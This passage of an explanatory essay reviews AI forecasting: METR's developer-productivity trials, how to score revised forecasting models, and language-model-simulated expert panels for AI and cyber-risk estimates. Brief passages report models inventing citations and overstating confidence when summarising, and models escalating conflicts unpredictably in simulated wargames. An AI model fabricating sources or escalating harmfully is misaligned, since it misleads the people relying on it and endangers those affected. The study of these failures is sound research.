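The December revision moved the forecasts later by about three years, and the April revision moved them earlier by about a year and a half. The forecasters may have overreacted one of those times, or the evidence may have pointed in different directions. Readers could judge this better if the project published the model's result after each separate change, because they could then see how much of the April revision came from METR's new measurements and how much from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's reading of them.

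### When a measured speed-up contradicted the experts

One judgment that matters in such a model is how much AI speeds up programming, which METR tested experimentally. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

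Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Among outside experts, economists expected a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they could not.

After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This estimate was only four percentage points closer to the truth than their original forecast, which was off by more than 40. A second round of elicitation would have changed the number slightly but still wrongly predicted that AI would save time. The economists and the researchers made the same mistake, and adding their forecasts would have made the average worse.

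The result applies to a narrow case because the developers knew their projects unusually well, which leaves less for AI to contribute, and used the tools of early 2025. The study had so few developers that the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were weak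 evidence of how much. It then began redesigning the experiment.

The later estimate of 18% is close to the 20% that the developers reported in 2025, but it doesn't show that they were right, because they were asked about older tools. A forecaster who put 20% into a model in early 2025 would have used the wrong number for that time, even if AI tools later happened to improve enough to make it right. A time saving on individual tasks also isn't the same as the speed-up of AI research as a whole. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI shortens it by 18%, the project takes only 9% less time.

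### How to test whether feedback helps

A revised model almost always fits past data better than the old one, because its makers have seen those data. To find out whether the feedback improved the model, they have to save the old version, the new version and a simple trend extrapolation on the same day, then later score all three against outcomes that were unknown that day.

Suppose METR's time horizon for the best AI system is one hour when the old and revised versions of a model are saved. For a year later, a simple trend that doubles every six months predicts four hours, the old version predicts six and the revised version predicts nine. If the result is eight hours, the trend is off by a full doubling, the old version by 0.4 of a doubling and the revised version by less than 0.2, so the revision has helped and both versions have beaten the trend. If the result is four and a half hours,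 the trend is closest, and the revised version, off by a full doubling, does worse than the old one.

A single outcome can't show whether feedback improved a model, and several benchmarks that rise together provide little more evidence than one. A test therefore needs outcomes with different causes, measured over several periods. It should also include quantities that may grow more slowly than expected, such as the time developers save. Otherwise, any revision towards faster progress will look like an improvement whenever AI progresses quickly.

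Saving a separate version of the model after each kind of change would show how that change affected the scores. If correcting errors and adding data improved the scores but the forecasters' new opinions did not, the forecasters could keep the corrections and data and drop the new opinions. Correcting an arithmetical error is right whatever the score, since a model containing one may be accurate only because another error offsets it.

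No one appears to have made this sort of comparison for the AI Futures model or SaferAI's models. The grading of *AI 2027* compared a scenario with events, not a revised model with the one it replaced. SaferAI says it has not yet checked its models against real incidents. Sarma and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, which lacks both resolved forecasts for checking calibration and independent validation of its influential models. They recommend that, as already happens with climate and economic models, outsiders challenge the main assumptions and compare forecasts with outcomes as they become known.

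The AI Futures Project can run the test more easily, because its versions are dated and METR's measurements provide outcomes within months. Cyber-risk models are harder to score because companies often hide attacks, criminals don't publish their failures, and ransom payments vary greatly from year to year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes a rough check: if a model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses show no effect, the model needs a review. But defenders may also have improved, which the current models assume doesn't happen.

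Scoring the parameters as well as the total would help. If the forecast is 20 groups with a 10% success rate, and there turn out to be 40 groups with a 5% success rate, five attempts per group produce ten successful attacks in both cases. The forecast total would be correct, but police who relied on the forecast would be looking for half as many groups as there were.

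## Can language models stand in for the expert panel?

The best forecasting systems built on language models now roughly match skilled human forecasters on short-range questions. Nobody has shown that they do as well on the long-range, conditional questions that experts answer in studies of AI risk. Organisers use language models to summarise human panellists' written comments between rounds, to play the experts, or to make forecasts that compete with people's, and a model may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

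### Helping a human panel

If 50 panellists each comment on 20 questions, the facilitator has 1,000 comments to digest before the next round. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that this work can introduce bias because the facilitator has to interpret what the experts meant. It proposes that the facilitator share the work with an AI system.

Models make mistakes of their own when they summarise. Sarma and colleagues found invented citations, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in the sources in the drafts that three models wrote for their review of AGI forecasting. In a Delphi study, a model could make one panellist's tentative guess sound firm and lead the others to revise their forecasts because of it. An organiser could guard against this by asking panellists to approve the summary of their own comments before anyone else sees it.

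Some researchers combine AI with a "real-time" Delphi, which has no fixed rounds and updates the group's results as answers arrive. *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi* (Calleo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) does this for scenarios about particular places, and Yuri Calleo and Francesco Pilla have proposed a Real-Time AI Delphi. Because there are no rounds, the organiser has to hide the results from each expert until they have answered, or latecomers may follow the earlier answers.

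AI agents can also link human discussions. *Hyperconnected Teams Outperform Prediction Markets by 7 Points in Forecasting Accuracy* (2026), a press release from Unanimous AI, which sells such a system, reports that teams of 25 to 30 sports fans beat the bookmakers' handicap on basketball games about 62% of the time. Each team discussed a game for five minutes while AI agents combined the fans' arguments into a forecast. Over 60 games, someone tossing a coin would do as well about one time in twenty, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of games.

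### How a simulated panel works

*Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, replaces everyone on the panel with a language model:

1. The organisers write several personas, which are short descriptions of experts, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. They give each persona to a separate copy of the model.
2. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence and independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons.
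3. Another copy, the mediator, summarises the numbers and the main arguments without saying who made them.
4. Each simulated expert reads the summary and revises or keeps its estimate.
5. The organisers take the mean or median.

Lorenz and Fritz used this procedure to repeat the study in which nine human experts had estimated the parameters of a ransomware model. Five simulated experts based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed two rounds in 11 minutes for about $11. The human version took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

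To test accuracy against known values, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the simulated experts the other systems' scores, and asked them to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the mean of the other systems' scores as the estimate gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

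The models might have remembered the scores from their training data, so the researchers also asked them to recall the scores on one benchmark without seeing any other scores. Their errors were then about three to four times as large. For systems whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the errors were only slightly larger than before. Memory therefore explains little of their accuracy.

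These tests used a single round, however, so they don't show whether feedback would improve the estimates. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar systems is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will use a future AI system. Even on the easier task, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

### What agreement with human experts can show

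When the answers aren't known, researchers usually compare simulated experts with human ones. In the pilot study of AI-assisted malware, GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one human panel, but the two panels were 16.6 points apart, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other. Since nobody knows which panel was right, being close to one isn't evidence of accuracy.

For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues compared their nine human experts with five personas given to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The personas' estimates also varied less than the humans' did, and sometimes implied that an AI system that could solve harder tasks would help attackers less. A second round made little difference, so the team used only one.

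When *Scalable Delphi* put the same questions to two other models, the results for quantities were very different. These are the median estimates for attackers using the most capable AI system considered:

| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

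Multiplying medians gives only a rough total, but by this measure Opus 4.1's forecasts implied 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' forecasts did. An organiser who picked a different model would have reported a very different risk. The two projects share an author and used similar personas, so they aren't fully independent tests.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the model. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted an estimate of the amount paid by victims who do pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Feedback then made the Opus panel worse, because the one expert that had interpreted the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was far above the rest. Its counterpart on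 the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had read the question differently.

After the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Rerunning a human panel to fix a wording mistake would take weeks. But the gap between the simulated and human estimates exposed the problem, and an organiser with no human panel would have had less reason to look for it.

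### Fifty experts from one model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger simulated panel. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and the researchers wanted probabilities for the doubts that might undermine one. They assigned 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist, to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They raised the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, because at the lowest setting the copies answered too much alike. The panel answered up to five times, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 points.

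On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. But calibration is only part of accuracy. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans', which can improve calibration even if the panel is worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The number of experts on such a panel says little about how much independent judgment it contains. If all the experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have the same correlation, then

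equivalent number of independent experts = number of experts ÷ (1 + (number of experts − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, fifty experts provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Raising a model's temperature can reduce the correlation by adding random variation, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

*Scalable Delphi* provides some evidence that personas have little effect on the estimates. In the first round on the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference fell to 0.5 points between personas but only to 4.4 between models. In a separate test on the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only two or three points.

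Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to simulated experts whose estimates changed least between rounds. Dalkey found that people who kept their answers were more accurate than those who changed them, probably because they knew more to begin with. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so there is no similar reason to trust those whose estimates changed least. The team also ran the procedure ten times and got similar results, for example a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, with a standard deviation of 6 points. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but the model could be making the same mistake every time.

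### When models see one another's forecasts

If roles add little independence, using different models might add more. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. In groups of three, models first forecast each question independently. Each model then saw all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and was told to criticise the reasoning and update its own forecast.

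Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of these models. The researchers used Gemini to condense Metaculus users' comments on each question into three pieces of information. In some groups every model received all three pieces, and in others each model received a different one.

Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by its log loss:

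log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A lower log loss is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does because it has no upper limit.

| Models in the group | Information | First forecast | Revised forecast | Change | p-value |
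|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three different | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three copies | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Revision helped the mixed groups slightly and did not help the groups of copies. The one statistically significant improvement amounts to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The researchers ran four tests without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for this improvement is weaker than its p-value suggests. If revision had no effect, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

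The contrast between the two kinds of group is more convincing. When all the models had the same information, the changes for mixed groups and groups of copies differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error if we treat the groups as independent. The copies are also a partial control because they answered twice too. If reconsidering a question were enough to improve forecasts, theirs should have improved as well. The difference probably arises because copies make similar mistakes, so their errors cancel out less and their reasons add little new information.

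The experiment can't show whether models benefit from pooling what they know. Schneider and Schramm expected revision to help most when each model had different information, but the extra information did not significantly improve even the first forecasts. The summaries may have left out whatever was useful in the original comments.

Leaked answers are another possible problem. If one model's training data included an outcome, that model could pass the answer to the other two, which would look like a benefit of mixing models. Schneider and Schramm write that all the models' training data ended before the questions appeared. But Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, after the quarter in which the tournament took place. This doesn't show that any answers leaked, but repeating the experiment on questions that are still open would rule out leakage.

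### Have models caught up with human forecasters?

Comparisons with human forecasters go out of date within months. In February 2026, Metaculus reported in *Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy* that humans were still ahead. It projected that AI would overtake the site's community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

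Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the scores were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference could remain. The article, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, also compares the tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Still, luck probably doesn't explain why several AI systems rank near the top.

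The leading systems do much more than the simulated experts described above. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. When the blogger asked one system for the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, it read 16 websites in the first two minutes and answered 7% after five. Some developers have models from different companies debate a question, which fits Schneider and Schramm's result. But these developers also use other methods, such as buying access to unusual data, so we can't tell how much the debate contributes.

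A good record on questions that resolve within months doesn't show that the 7% is reliable. Most questions in AI risk models are also conditional, such as how often attacks would succeed if criminals had a particular AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blogger expected AI systems to improve gradually on such questions, but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. These experts were working on a benchmark to measure the systems' ability.

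Some researchers have asked simulated panels about the future of AI. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses qualitative forecasts on the grounds that numerical prediction becomes very difficult when the forces behind a change are also changing. That may be true, but qualitative forecasts provide no probabilities to score.

### Models as players and adjudicators

Language models can also take part in tabletop exercises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play eight imaginary countries while another model described the consequences of their moves. All five models tested as players escalated conflicts to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict.

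The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with simulated teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human and simulated teams broadly agreed but differed significantly in the specific actions they chose. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players were implausibly harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, which is further evidence that giving a model a role may change little. Newer models may play better, so these experiments need repeating.

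A model used as the adjudicator could rule more consistently than several human facilitators. It could also repeat the same misjudgment in every game, and running more games would not correct it.

Negotiations that are still going on would test simulated players more fairly than the conflicts Kesten Green used to test human role-play. The organisers would record the simulated outcomes before the real parties decide. Green's conflicts have the advantage that the real decisions are known, but his studies have been in print for years, and a model could recognise a conflict despite the disguise.
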